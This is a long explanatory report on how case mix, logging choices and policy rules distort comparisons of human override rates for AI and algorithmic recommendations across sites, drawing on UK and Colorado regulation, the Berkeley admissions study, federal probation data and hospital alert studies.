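# Comparing human approval of AI recommendations across sites: how case mix misleads and how audits can control for it

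## What do approval and override rates measure, and why are they compared between sites?

In human review of automated recommendations, software proposes a decision about a case and a person accepts or changes it. Employers use this arrangement to screen job applications, lenders to assess credit, and public bodies to look for fraud in benefit claims. The software may be a recent AI model, an older points-based score or a fixed set of rules. An organisation that stores both the proposal and the final decision can calculate how often the two agree. Auditors use this rate to judge whether staff are really reviewing the proposals. They also compare it between sites, such as offices or hospitals, to find places where staff approve everything or overturn proposals erratically.

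Most organisations that use AI report some checking of this sort. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, cites government research in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) in which 84% of AI adopters said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and don't show what reviewers do in individual cases, which is what approval and override rates count.

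### One case, from recommendation to log

In an invented example, a retail chain hires through two regional offices, Leeds and Bristol. Both use a tool that analyses applicants' written answers, marks each applicant green, amber or red, and recommends an interview or a rejection. In Leeds, the tool gives a red mark to an applicant for a shop manager's post and recommends rejection. A hiring manager reads the applicant's answers and CV, sees that she ran a shop of the same size for six years under a job title that the tool gives no weight, and invites her to an interview. One line in the office's log records the recommendation, the final decision, the manager's name, the time and a reason.

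The hiring manager is the *reviewer*, the person who approves or overrides the recommendation in a single case. Leeds is the *site*. Because the final decision differs from the recommendation, the line counts as an override; had the manager rejected the applicant, it would have counted as an approval. The *override rate* of the Leeds office is then

override rate = recommendations that reviewers reject or change ÷ recommendations that reviewers review

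and its *approval rate* is one minus that share. A rate taken straight from the log, with no allowance for the kinds of case the office received, is a *crude rate*.

The log does not record whether the tool was right. The manager caught a mistake if the applicant was qualified and overturned a correct recommendation if she was not, but the log entry is the same in both cases. Separating the two takes three more quantities, all of which require some outside knowledge of the right answer. The *AI error share* is the share of a site's reviewed cases in which the recommendation is wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that they override. An office can compute its override rate from the first day of logging, but it may never learn the other three quantities, because nobody finds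 out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

### How recording choices change the count

Even the simple rate depends on the log's design. Suppose the tool issues 1,000 recommendations for Leeds in a month. It rejects 400 applicants automatically, and no person sees those files. The other 600 go to the hiring managers, who approve 200 rejections in batches, with one click per screen of names, and open the remaining 400 one at a time. Of those 400, they approve 310, reverse 30, change 40 in part (for example, to an interview for an assistant's post where the tool proposed one for manager) and refer 20 to head office without deciding.

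| What counts as an override | Out of which cases | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outright reversals | All 1,000 recommendations | 3.0% |
| Outright reversals | The 600 sent to managers | 5.0% |
| Reversals and partial changes | The 600 sent to managers | 11.7% |
| Reversals, partial changes and escalations | The 600 sent to managers | 15.0% |
| Reversals, partial changes and escalations | The 400 opened one at a time | 22.5% |

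The managers did the same things in every row. Two offices whose managers behave identically could therefore report rates of 3% and 22.5% because they log differently, and an auditor who did not ask about the log would look for a difference in the staff.

Under the definition above, a partial change is an override because the reviewer changed the recommendation. An escalation is neither an approval nor an override until someone decides the case, and each site's rates then depend on who is recorded as making the decision. If head office reverses the recommendation in 12 of the 20 cases and those decisions are recorded under head office, the Leeds figures will not reflect the Leeds managers' doubts.

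Some overrides also involve no doubt about the recommendation. If the chain has a rule that every current employee who applies gets an interview, a manager who interviews a red-marked employee is following the rule. This is a *policy override*, one that a rule requires or specifically permits for a category of case, and an auditor can't learn anything about the manager's judgment from it. A *discretionary override* is based on the reviewer's own view of the case. If a log has no field for the reason, it records both kinds of override the same way.

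Batch approvals raise a harder problem, because it is doubtful whether they are reviews. The ICO found a similar practice when it examined hiring, in a report that drew on contacts with more than 30 employers. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* dates the report to 31 March 2026. The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked to reject. Its test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it, or merely applies the system's output without meaningful consideration.

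If nobody in Leeds looked at the 200 red files, they belong with the 400 automatic rejections under that test, but they are logged as reviewed cases, each with a manager's name. The 11.7% in the table would then average two practices, because the managers changed 17.5% of the recommendations they opened and none of those they approved in batches. An office's overall rate can look unremarkable even when nobody considers one category of applicants.

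Cases that never reach a reviewer also affect the override rate, because they are left out of the denominator. If Leeds switched off automatic rejection and its managers approved the tool's recommendations in all 400 extra cases, the override rate would fall from 11.7% to 7%, though the number of overrides would stay the same. An office that lets the tool settle the easy cases alone will therefore tend to show a higher override rate than an office that sends everything to people. The ICO's audit toolkit suggests that organisations turn to manual review when automatic processing falls below acceptable levels, so the pool of reviewed cases can also change from one month to the next.

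Reviews that follow a complaint should be counted separately. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human *involvement*, a person's part in making the decision, from human *intervention*, a review that someone can demand after a solely automated decision about them. People who demand a review presumably have more reason than most to think the decision was wrong. If a log pools their cases with routine ones, sites where applicants complain more will show more overrides.

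### Rubber-stamping, distrust, or neither

Auditors tend to interpret very high and very low approval rates in opposite ways. A very high rate looks like rubber-stamping, where the reviewer has stopped reviewing and only signs off on automated decisions. The ICO's hiring report gives some support to this suspicion. Most of the employers thought that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that in practice they were making solely automated ones. The employers also could not consistently show how they kept managers with many applications from relying too heavily on the scores.

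A very high override rate suggests that reviewers distrust the tool or each follow their own rules, but it can also point to a fault in the software. In its toolkit, the ICO warns that inappropriate actions by reviewers can introduce new errors, and it asks for a way to re-review decisions in case of a "rogue human reviewer". In its draft guidance, however, the ICO says the system may be at fault if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge.

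An approval rate alone can't show whether a tool is accurate or its reviewers are careless, because it measures agreement, which depends on both the recommendation and the reviewer. Careful reviewers approve correct recommendations, but careless reviewers approve incorrect ones too. A 97% approval rate could come from a tool that is wrong three times in a hundred and reviewers who catch every mistake, or from a much worse tool and reviewers who catch only a few of its mistakes. Similarly, managers who override 30% of recommendations may dislike the tool, or they may be conscientiously reviewing recommendations from a tool that handles their kind of applicant badly.

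Override rates are even less able to measure inconsistency, which means reviewers treating like cases differently, because they average over all cases. Two managers who each override 15% of their recommendations may be doing so for opposite kinds of applicant. If one manager overrides 5% and another 25%, they may still be applying identical standards to different sets of cases.

### What the regulators ask for

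The most direct request for override data comes from the ICO's audit toolkit. In the chapter *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log each time a human reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. This log gives only the numerator of an override rate. Calculating the rate also requires the number of approvals, and the ICO comes closer to requesting that in another item, which asks organisations to log review decisions and the considerations behind them. The ICO also wants reviewers to have training, independence and a manageable caseload. As an optional check that review is genuine, it suggests mystery shopping, in which testers feed in misleading information. The target accuracy rates and tolerances in the chapter apply to tests of the system's statistical accuracy. The chapter doesn't set a target override rate or mention case mix.

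The draft guidance on safeguards also contains neither of them. In it, the ICO asks for a record of how the human reviewed each contested decision and for monitoring of the outcomes. The draft dates from 31 March 2026. The consultation on it closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

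In the UK, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the special provisions on automated decisions. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), Colorado's statute has no such general exception for decisions that a human reviews, and it applies whenever the output is more than a trivial factor in the outcome. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Matt Staney, who writes a newsletter on recruitment, quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). Under Rule 6.2, an output about a person, such as a score or recommendation, is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while making the decision.

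An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, such as evidence that they independently reviewed substantial information other than the output and had the time reasonably necessary, the authority and the expertise to do so. The employer can also show that it made a decision "not consistent with the ADMT output" (ADMT is the law's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology). An override therefore has some legal value in Colorado as a sign of independent judgment. It is reasonable to treat a single override this way, but risky to make a habit of it, because an employer whose tool is usually right will have few disagreements to show, however closely its managers read the files.

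The same difficulty arose when the rules were drafted. The National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* describes an option published in August that applied the presumption when the outcome was consistent with the output. Employers could rebut it by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. The October interim draft kept agreement as a condition, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that stakeholders at the 26 October hearing disagreed about cases in which the tool and an independent reviewer reach the same result. Commenters also asked whether meaningful review should depend on the review's independence and quality or on whether the reviewer changes the outcome.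 Under the adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, it is enough that the employer reviewed the output, whether or not the decision matched it.

The Colorado statute sets standards for the reviewer's conduct when a rejected applicant requests a review. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override, consider the relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output and not default to it. None of the provisions that Staney or Lathrop GPM describe contains a target override rate or an allowance for case mix. The closest provision to a statistical requirement is in the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which would have developers give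 their customers instructions for monitoring the tool, including, as appropriate, collecting and analyzing aggregate data, but does not specify which data.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI bars the Attorney General from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on the company's motion.

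### Why auditors turn to other sites

These requirements give an auditor a log but no target rate to compare it with. An override rate of 11.7% is neither high nor low in itself, and no regulator has said what the rate should be. The obvious substitute is the rate at another office that uses the same tool under the same rules. If Bristol overrides 4% of its recommendations and Leeds 11.7%, and both keep their logs in the same way, the difference seems to come from the reviewers rather than the software or the policy. The chain's head office will then conclude that Bristol's reviewers are careless, or that those in Leeds do not trust the tool.

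But the offices do not receive the same applications. Leeds may be hiring shop managers with long, irregular careers, while Bristol hires seasonal staff, whose files are short and for whom the AI's recommendations are easy to accept. A site's *case mix* is the make-up of its cases by type, difficulty, risk and recommendation. When case mix affects the override rate and differs between the offices, the comparison suffers from *confounding*, which means that the gap in the rates reflects the cases as well as the reviewers, and the crude figures do not show how much each contributes. The chain wants to know whether the reviewers in Leeds and Bristol would act alike if they had the same cases, but its log does not record this.

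## How can identical reviewers produce different override rates?

Suppose reviewers in the retail chain's Leeds and Bristol offices catch the same share of the tool's mistakes and wrongly overturn the same share of its correct recommendations. One office could still override twice as often as the other if the tool makes more mistakes on that office's cases.

### The override formula

Take a site that reviews N recommendations, and let e be its AI error share. Then eN of the recommendations are wrong and the other (1 − e)N are correct. Reviewers override a share h of the wrong ones, where h is the catch rate, and a share f of the correct ones, where f is the false override rate. Adding the two groups of overrides and dividing by N gives

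override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds at every site. The catch rate and the false override rate describe what reviewers do. Reviewers have no control over the AI error share, which is how often the tool is wrong on the cases that come in.

A hypothetical benefits agency has offices in York, Hull and Derby, and each reviews 2,000 AI recommendations a month. York gets straightforward claims, on which the AI is wrong 5% of the time. Hull and Derby get complicated ones, on which it is wrong 20% of the time. Reviewers in York and Hull catch 80% of wrong recommendations, while reviewers in Derby catch only 23.75%. All three offices overturn 5% of correct recommendations.

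| Office | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Missed | Correct ones overturned | All overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | 100 | 80 | 20 | 95 | 175 | 8.75% |
| Hull | 400 | 320 | 80 | 80 | 400 | 20% |
| Derby | 400 | 95 | 305 | 80 | 175 | 8.75% |

York's and Hull's reviewers are identical in every respect that matters here, yet Hull's override rate is more than double York's. Reading a sample of the overrides would mislead an auditor further, because 54% of York's overrides (95 of 175) overturn a correct recommendation, compared with 20% of Hull's (80 of 400). York's reviewers would seem to override less often than Hull's and to be wrong more often when they do.

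The formula can also be written as f + e × (h − f), which makes the effect of case mix easier to see. In York and Hull, h is 75 percentage points higher than f, so each extra point of AI error share adds 0.75 points to the override rate. Differences in the AI error share therefore distort a comparison most when reviewers are good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If reviewers cannot tell them apart, h equals f, and the override rate stays at f however often the tool errs.

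It is less clear how large the gap is in practice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child welfare call workers who used a risk score, an older kind of tool, to help decide which reports to take forward. Some of the scores were miscalculated. Workers overrode the tool more often when it wrongly labelled a case as mandatory to take forward than they did across all cases with that label, but they still took 57% of the wrongly labelled cases forward. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), however, concludes from other experiments that people's judgments about when to depart from an algorithm are typically incorrect.

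York's reviewers are sixteen times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. Most of their overrides are still mistakes, because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one.

The catch rate can also change with the cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, success in catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability. Suppose the errors in Hull's claims become harder to spot, and the same reviewers now catch 40% of them. The AI error share is still 20%, but the override rate falls from 20% to 12%. Two sites with identical reviewers and the same AI error share can therefore report different override rates.

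### Can the tool's error rate serve as a target?

Perfect reviewers would override every wrong recommendation and no correct ones, so their override rate would equal the share of recommendations the AI gets wrong. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, uses this idea to build a benchmark for banks whose experts confirm or override credit ratings proposed by a statistical model. He calls the share of wrong proposals the "natural" override rate. A bank cannot observe this rate directly, so he approximates it from the model's power to separate borrowers who will default from those who won't. A weak model has a higher natural rate than a strong one, so a bank should tolerate more overrides of the weak model.

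Tasche treats the natural rate as an upper limit. If the override rate is higher, either the experts have overturned correct ratings or the model is worse than the bank believed. Either problem needs fixing. If the override rate is lower, the experts may have missed errors, or the model may be better than expected.

This is better than a single target for all sites, because the limit rises with the difficulty of the cases, but it doesn't separate good reviewers from bad ones. York's override rate of 8.75% is above its natural rate of 5%, while Hull's 20% equals its natural rate, even though Hull's reviewers miss 80 errors and add 80 new ones. A bank that applied the limit would investigate York but not Hull. It would have some reason to worry about York, where reviewers introduce more errors (95) than they remove (80), but it would be wrong to conclude that York's reviewers are worse.

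### Equal rates can hide careless review

York and Derby both report an override rate of 8.75%, so comparing the rates gives head office no reason to visit either site, even though Derby's reviewers miss 305 wrong recommendations a month and York's miss 20.

An auditor can calculate an upper limit on a site's catch rate only if they know the AI error share. The limit is the override rate divided by that share. At Derby, the tool was wrong in 20% of cases. Even if all 175 overrides corrected errors, reviewers caught no more than 175 of the 400 errors, or 43.75%.

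Researchers run into the same problem when they compare reviewers with their own earlier behaviour. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. The share of reviews that requested changes, the nearest thing to an override here, fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

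The fall in change requests could mean that the code got better or that the reviewers got careless. With the invented York and Hull rates (h = 80%, f = 5%), the fall would occur if the AI error share dropped from 8.3% to 0.8%. It would also occur if the AI error share stayed at 8.3% and the catch rate dropped from 80% to 12%.

Yu and colleagues lean towards declining scrutiny as the explanation for the higher approval rate. Reviewers wrote 22% fewer inline comments per review, although the typical submission did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. This evidence is suggestive, but reviewers would also write fewer comments if there were less to criticise. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that the higher approval rate was deserved.

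In a simulation, an analyst can fix one quantity and vary another. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models a review of US food-aid payments in which an AI system flags possible errors. It keeps the share of flags that point to real errors at 80% and varies the reviewers' success in correcting those errors from 60% to 100%. When people review only flagged cases, the number of jurisdictions that reach the study's target rises from 17 to 21. An auditor can attribute that increase to the reviewers because nothing else changed, whereas two real offices rarely differ only in their reviewers.

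### How the ranking of two sites can reverse

Because of case mix, a site can also override more often than another on every kind of case yet have a lower overall override rate. In another invented comparison, Sites A and B each review 1,000 cases, which are either routine or complex.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 200 | 800 |
| Routine cases overridden | 10 (5%) | 48 (6%) |
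| Complex cases | 800 | 200 |
| Complex cases overridden | 240 (30%) | 70 (35%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **All cases overridden** | **250 (25%)** | **118 (11.8%)** |

Site B overrides more often than site A on both routine and complex cases, but its crude rate is less than half of A's. Reviewers at both sites override complex cases much more often than routine ones, and A has four times as many complex cases. If both sites had the same mix of cases, B would have the higher rate for any mix, which is why methods such as standardization recalculate the rates for a common mix.

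A site's crude rate is the average of its rates for each type of case, weighted by its case mix. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) gives the example of a hospital where 60% of patients in one category die and 20% in another. Its overall death rate is 50%, rather than the plain average of 40%, because three quarters of its patients are in the more dangerous category. Likewise, Site A's crude rate is close to its rate for complex cases, and Site B's is close to its rate for routine ones.

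The ranking can reverse even when the mixes are less lopsided than 80% and 20%. If c is the share of complex cases, A's crude override rate in percent is 5 + 25c and B's is 6 + 29c. When 80% of A's cases are complex, the ranking stays reversed as long as fewer than about 65% of B's are.

If the tool is never wrong on routine cases and wrong on a third of complex ones, the override formula gives A's rates for reviewers who catch 80% of errors and overturn 5% of correct recommendations. It gives B's rates for reviewers who catch 93% and overturn 6%. Head office would then be criticising the site that catches more errors. But the figures in the table would also fit if B's reviewers caught the same 80% as A's and overturned more correct recommendations.

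Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. According to *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025), Karl Pearson had mentioned a similar effect in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, and Colin Blyth introduced the name in a 1972 paper. The 2025 paper also examines whether the conclusion can reverse again each time an analyst accounts for another variable. If it can, an auditor who splits cases into routine and complex might find that a further split reverses the result again.

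### The Berkeley admissions study

The classic real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, analysed 12,763 applications. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, so 277 fewer women were admitted than if the rates had been equal. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

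Departments made the decisions, so the researchers looked for the ones responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, only four showed a statistically significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six showed a significant bias against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

The apparent bias against women arose because they tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering. The researchers multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who applied there, which gave an expected total of about 1,433 women admitted. The university had admitted 1,493, a small bias in women's favour.

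*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments, which received 2,691 applications from men and 1,835 from women. The rounded shares below come from its counts.

| Department | Share of men's applications | Share of women's applications | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
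| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 100% | 100% | 45% | 30% |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, so the reversal is less complete than in the invented table, where Site B overrides more on both kinds of case.

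In an audit of overrides, the two sexes in the study correspond to two sites, the departments to kinds of case, and admission to an override. The study's conclusion depends on the assumption that the men and women who applied to a given department were equally well qualified. Bickel and colleagues made this assumption because checking it would have been enormously difficult. An auditor who compares complex cases at two sites similarly assumes that "complex" means the same thing at both.

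*Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) describes a search for the court's opinion and concludes that Berkeley was never sued over these figures, contrary to a popular version of the story. Bickel and colleagues did warn, however, that federal agencies relying on the pooled figures would have felt justified in withholding substantial research funding from the university. A head office that disciplines reviewers because of a crude override rate would be making the same mistake.

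### How sites come to have different cases

The simplest cause is a difference in local populations. US federal probation officers in 94 judicial districts use the same points-based score, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to sort people under supervision into four risk levels. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) studied 58,524 of these assessments and found that override rates varied with the type of offence. A district on the Mexican border and one with a financial centre will supervise different kinds of offender, so their override rates could differ even if their officers would judge any given case the same way.

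*Referral rules* determine which local cases reach a reviewer. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI review of requests for certain procedures in six states. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that technology companies use AI to issue initial decisions, and that a licensed clinician must sign off before any request is formally denied. A clinician therefore has to see the proposed denials but not the proposed approvals. Clinicians will probably have less to overturn at a company whose system proposes denial only in the clearest cases than at one whose system proposes it freely. Neither company's override rate would be comparable with that of an insurer whose staff review every request.

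The *direction of the recommendation* matters because reviewers often override one kind of recommendation more readily than another. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently detain defendants despite recommendations to release them. Suppose judges at two courts all override 30% of release recommendations and 5% of detention recommendations. If the tool recommends release in 80% of cases at one court and 40% at the other, the courts' override rates will be 25% and 15%.

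Some tools and rules make overrides in one direction almost impossible. Cohen and colleagues found that only 2% of the probation officers' overrides lowered a person's risk level, and officers can't raise anyone who is already at the highest level. Tasche notes that banks may allow only downgrades, or forbid overrides of ratings above a certain grade. Under the second rule, experts at a branch whose borrowers mostly have top ratings can change few of the proposed ratings.

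*Policy overrides* are more common at sites that receive more of the cases a rule covers. Suppose a rule requires an override for a category that makes up 2% of cases at one site and 10% at another. If reviewers would otherwise have approved every recommendation in that category, the rule alone creates a gap of eight percentage points in override rates. In the probation data, 68% of overrides were for policy reasons, mainly a policy on sex offenders.

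The auditor may not be able to remove policy overrides by filtering the log. Officers recorded 3,121 overrides as discretionary, about 57% of the total. Cohen and colleagues analysed the written reasons and found that 45% of the discretionary overrides were policy overrides, which reduced the discretionary share to about a third. If one site labels its overrides more carefully than another, the two will seem to differ in their use of discretion.

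*Automatic clearance* removes easy cases from the reviewed pool, as in the Leeds example. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported in January that Medicare's administrators were considering a "gold carding" scheme, which would exempt healthcare providers from prior authorization if enough of their requests were approved. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the official guide to the Medicare test, lists a clarification of an exemption program among its February changes. When providers with good records leave the process, the remaining requests are likely to be harder on average, even if the same people review them.

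Software companies can change the case mix for many customers at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve every file change and command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting that lets the AI model make these permission decisions, with safeguards that monitor actions before they run. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* extends the setting to several subscription plans and reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that manual review can become habitual, but says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that careful users would approve too.

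Users who refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts have an override rate of 3%. If an automatic mode cleared 900 of the prompts they would have approved anyway, they would see only the other 100 and still refuse the same 30, so their override rate would rise to 30%.

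## How much do override rates depend on the kind of case in real systems?

In the invented comparison of Sites A and B, override rates ranged from 5% on routine cases to 35% on complex ones. Real rates can differ much more. US federal probation officers change the recommended risk level for 77% of people convicted of sex offences, but for only 3% of people convicted of immigration offences.

The most detailed records cover older tools, mainly points-based scores in criminal justice and rule-based warnings in hospitals. They show how much override rates can vary with the kind of case, but they are not estimates of how often people override current AI models. The evidence is mixed on whether a gap between two groups of reviewers disappears once the cases are alike, which is the question that matters most to an auditor.

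### How one national policy can separate two districts

In the probation system that Cohen and colleagues studied, an officer scores each person on 15 items, such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total, from 0 to 18, determines the person's risk level. An officer who disagrees can change the level if a supervisor approves. Officers did this in 9.4% of the 58,524 assessments, but the rate varied widely with the person's most serious conviction.

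| Conviction | Policy overrides | Discretionary overrides | All overrides | Assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 75.9% | 0.7% | 76.6% | 2,268 |
| Firearms | 9.9% | 2.5% | 12.4% | 8,667 |
| Violence | 7.2% | 3.3% | 10.5% | 2,809 |
| Other | 4.7% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 2,829 |
| White collar | 2.5% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 10,963 |
| Drugs | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 26,865 |
| Public order | 1.1% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1,417 |
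| Immigration | 1.6% | 1.8% | 3.4% | 2,581 |

People convicted of sex offences made up less than 4% of the assessments but about 32% of the overrides. This is because a national policy recommends that officers place anyone classified as a sex offender at the highest risk level while assessing them, whatever their score. The policy also permits overrides for persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness and young people with long criminal records. Cohen and colleagues attribute the higher override rates for firearms and violent offences to the provision on persistent violence.

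Suppose officers in two invented districts override each kind of offence at exactly the national rate. In the first district, 10% of the people under supervision have a conviction for a sex offence, 20% for firearms and 70% for drugs. In the second, 1% have a conviction for a sex offence, 40% for immigration and 59% for drugs. Multiplying each share by its rate and adding up gives the override rate to expect:

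first district: 0.10 × 76.6% + 0.20 × 12.4% + 0.70 × 5.0% = 13.6%

second district: 0.01 × 76.6% + 0.40 × 3.4% + 0.59 × 5.0% = 5.1%

The first district's rate is more than two and a half times the second's, although the officers behave identically. Repeating the calculation separately for each type of override shows where the gap comes from.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Policy overrides | 11.0% | 2.6% |
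| Discretionary overrides | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All overrides | 13.6% | 5.1% |

Nearly all of the gap in override rates between the two districts comes from policy overrides. An auditor who counted only discretionary overrides would find similar rates in both.

The auditor would need Cohen and colleagues' corrected labels to get that result. The national discretionary rate would be 5.3% under the officers' own labels, rather than 2.9%. Some of the mislabelled overrides involved sex offenders, so the first district would probably seem to use more discretion than the second.

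Sorting people by conviction does not fully identify whom the policy covers either. Officers made 2,717 overrides under the sex-offender provision, but at most about 1,700 of them can have concerned people whose most serious current conviction was a sex offence. The other thousand or so must have concerned people under supervision for something else. Two districts with the same mix of convictions could therefore have different numbers of people whom the policy covers.

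Discarding policy overrides can also mislead an audit, because officers do not apply the policy automatically. They left the risk level unchanged for 23% of people convicted of sex offences. Some of these people may already have been at the highest level, but if officers in one district neglected the policy, an audit of discretionary overrides alone would miss it.

A comparison by Cohen and colleagues shows how easily case mix can skew results. They note that the federal override rate, roughly 10%, falls within the 7% to 17% that other studies report for people who are not sex offenders. But the federal rate includes sex offenders, and leaving out everyone with a current conviction for a sex offence lowers it to about 6.7%, just below that range.

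### What moves discretionary overrides

Excluding policy overrides, the override rate depends more on a person's risk level than on the offence. Officers made discretionary changes for 4.3% of people whom the score placed at low risk, 2.6% at low/moderate, 1.9% at moderate and 0.2% at high. At these national rates, a district where 70% of people are at low risk and 30% at moderate would have a discretionary rate of 3.6%. If the proportions were swapped, the rate would be 2.6%. That difference of one percentage point is several times the difference that offence mix produced between the two invented districts.

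Part of the pattern does not reflect officers' judgment. Officers almost never lower a risk level, so a district where nearly everyone is high-risk would have an override rate near zero even if its officers were very sceptical.

In their written reasons for discretionary overrides, officers mentioned substance abuse in 35% of cases and location monitoring, such as an electronic tag, in 13%. Cohen and colleagues suspect that monitoring matters because it takes up officers' time, rather than because it signals a higher risk of reoffending. If so, officers will override more often in districts where courts order more monitoring, and the score does not record which districts those are.

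Cohen and colleagues report national rates, but no district rates and no statistical model that separates the effect of offence from that of district. If immigration cases are concentrated near the border, the 3.4% rate for immigration partly reflects how officers in border districts work. The calculation for the two districts treats each national rate as a property of the offence, so it assumes that officers elsewhere would handle those cases in the same way. That assumption is fairly safe for sex offences, because a written national policy drives the rate, but it is a guess for immigration and drug offences.

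### Do gaps between doctors survive adjustment?

Some hospital studies go further by comparing override rates between groups of doctors, both with and without adjusting for differences in their patients. The software in these studies warns a doctor when a prescription breaks a rule, for example because the dose is too high or the patient has an allergy. The doctor overrides the alert by keeping the order as it was. Doctors have already made a decision when they see the alert, which may be one reason they override far more often than probation officers do. An auditor can learn little about other systems from the overall override rate, but can learn from how the rate varies within a hospital.

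*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers 102,887 alerts in the emergency department of a teaching hospital in Seoul. The 611 doctors there came from many specialties and used the same software. They overrode 64% of the alerts. The override rate ranged from 49% for patients with nausea or vomiting to 86% for patients with lacerations. It was 57% for the most severe cases and 69% for the least severe.

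Yoo and colleagues compared groups of doctors using *odds ratios*. The odds of an override are the number of alerts overridden divided by the number followed. Internal medicine doctors overrode 10,623 alerts and followed 6,853, which gives odds of 1.55. For emergency physicians the odds were 1.78. Dividing 1.55 by 1.78 gives an odds ratio of 0.87, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The researchers then recalculated the ratios with a regression, a statistical model that adjusted for the doctor's seniority and specialty, the severity of the patient's condition and their main complaint, the type of alert and the category of drug.

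| Group of doctors | Override rate | Odds ratio before adjustment | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine (baseline for specialty) | 64.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Internal medicine | 60.8% | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Surgery | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Other departments | 65.5% | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Residents (baseline for seniority) | 64.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Fellows | 61.1% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Faculty | 55.9% | 0.71 | 0.73 |

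Internal medicine doctors seemed to accept alerts more readily than emergency physicians, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio, a range of values compatible with the data, is 0.99 to 1.07, which includes 1, or no difference. This is probably because internal medicine doctors treated more of the kinds of patients for whom all doctors override fewer alerts, such as those with abdominal pain (58% overridden) or those prescribed gastrointestinal drugs (55%). Yoo and colleagues do not report which factor in the adjustment accounted for the difference.

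Adjustment widened the gap between surgeons and emergency physicians. Their crude override rates were close, perhaps because surgeons treated more cuts and facial injuries, for which doctors overrode 80% or more of the alerts. Among comparable alerts, surgeons overrode less often. An auditor who looked only at the crude rates would have largely missed this difference, and would have seen one in internal medicine that the mix of cases explains.

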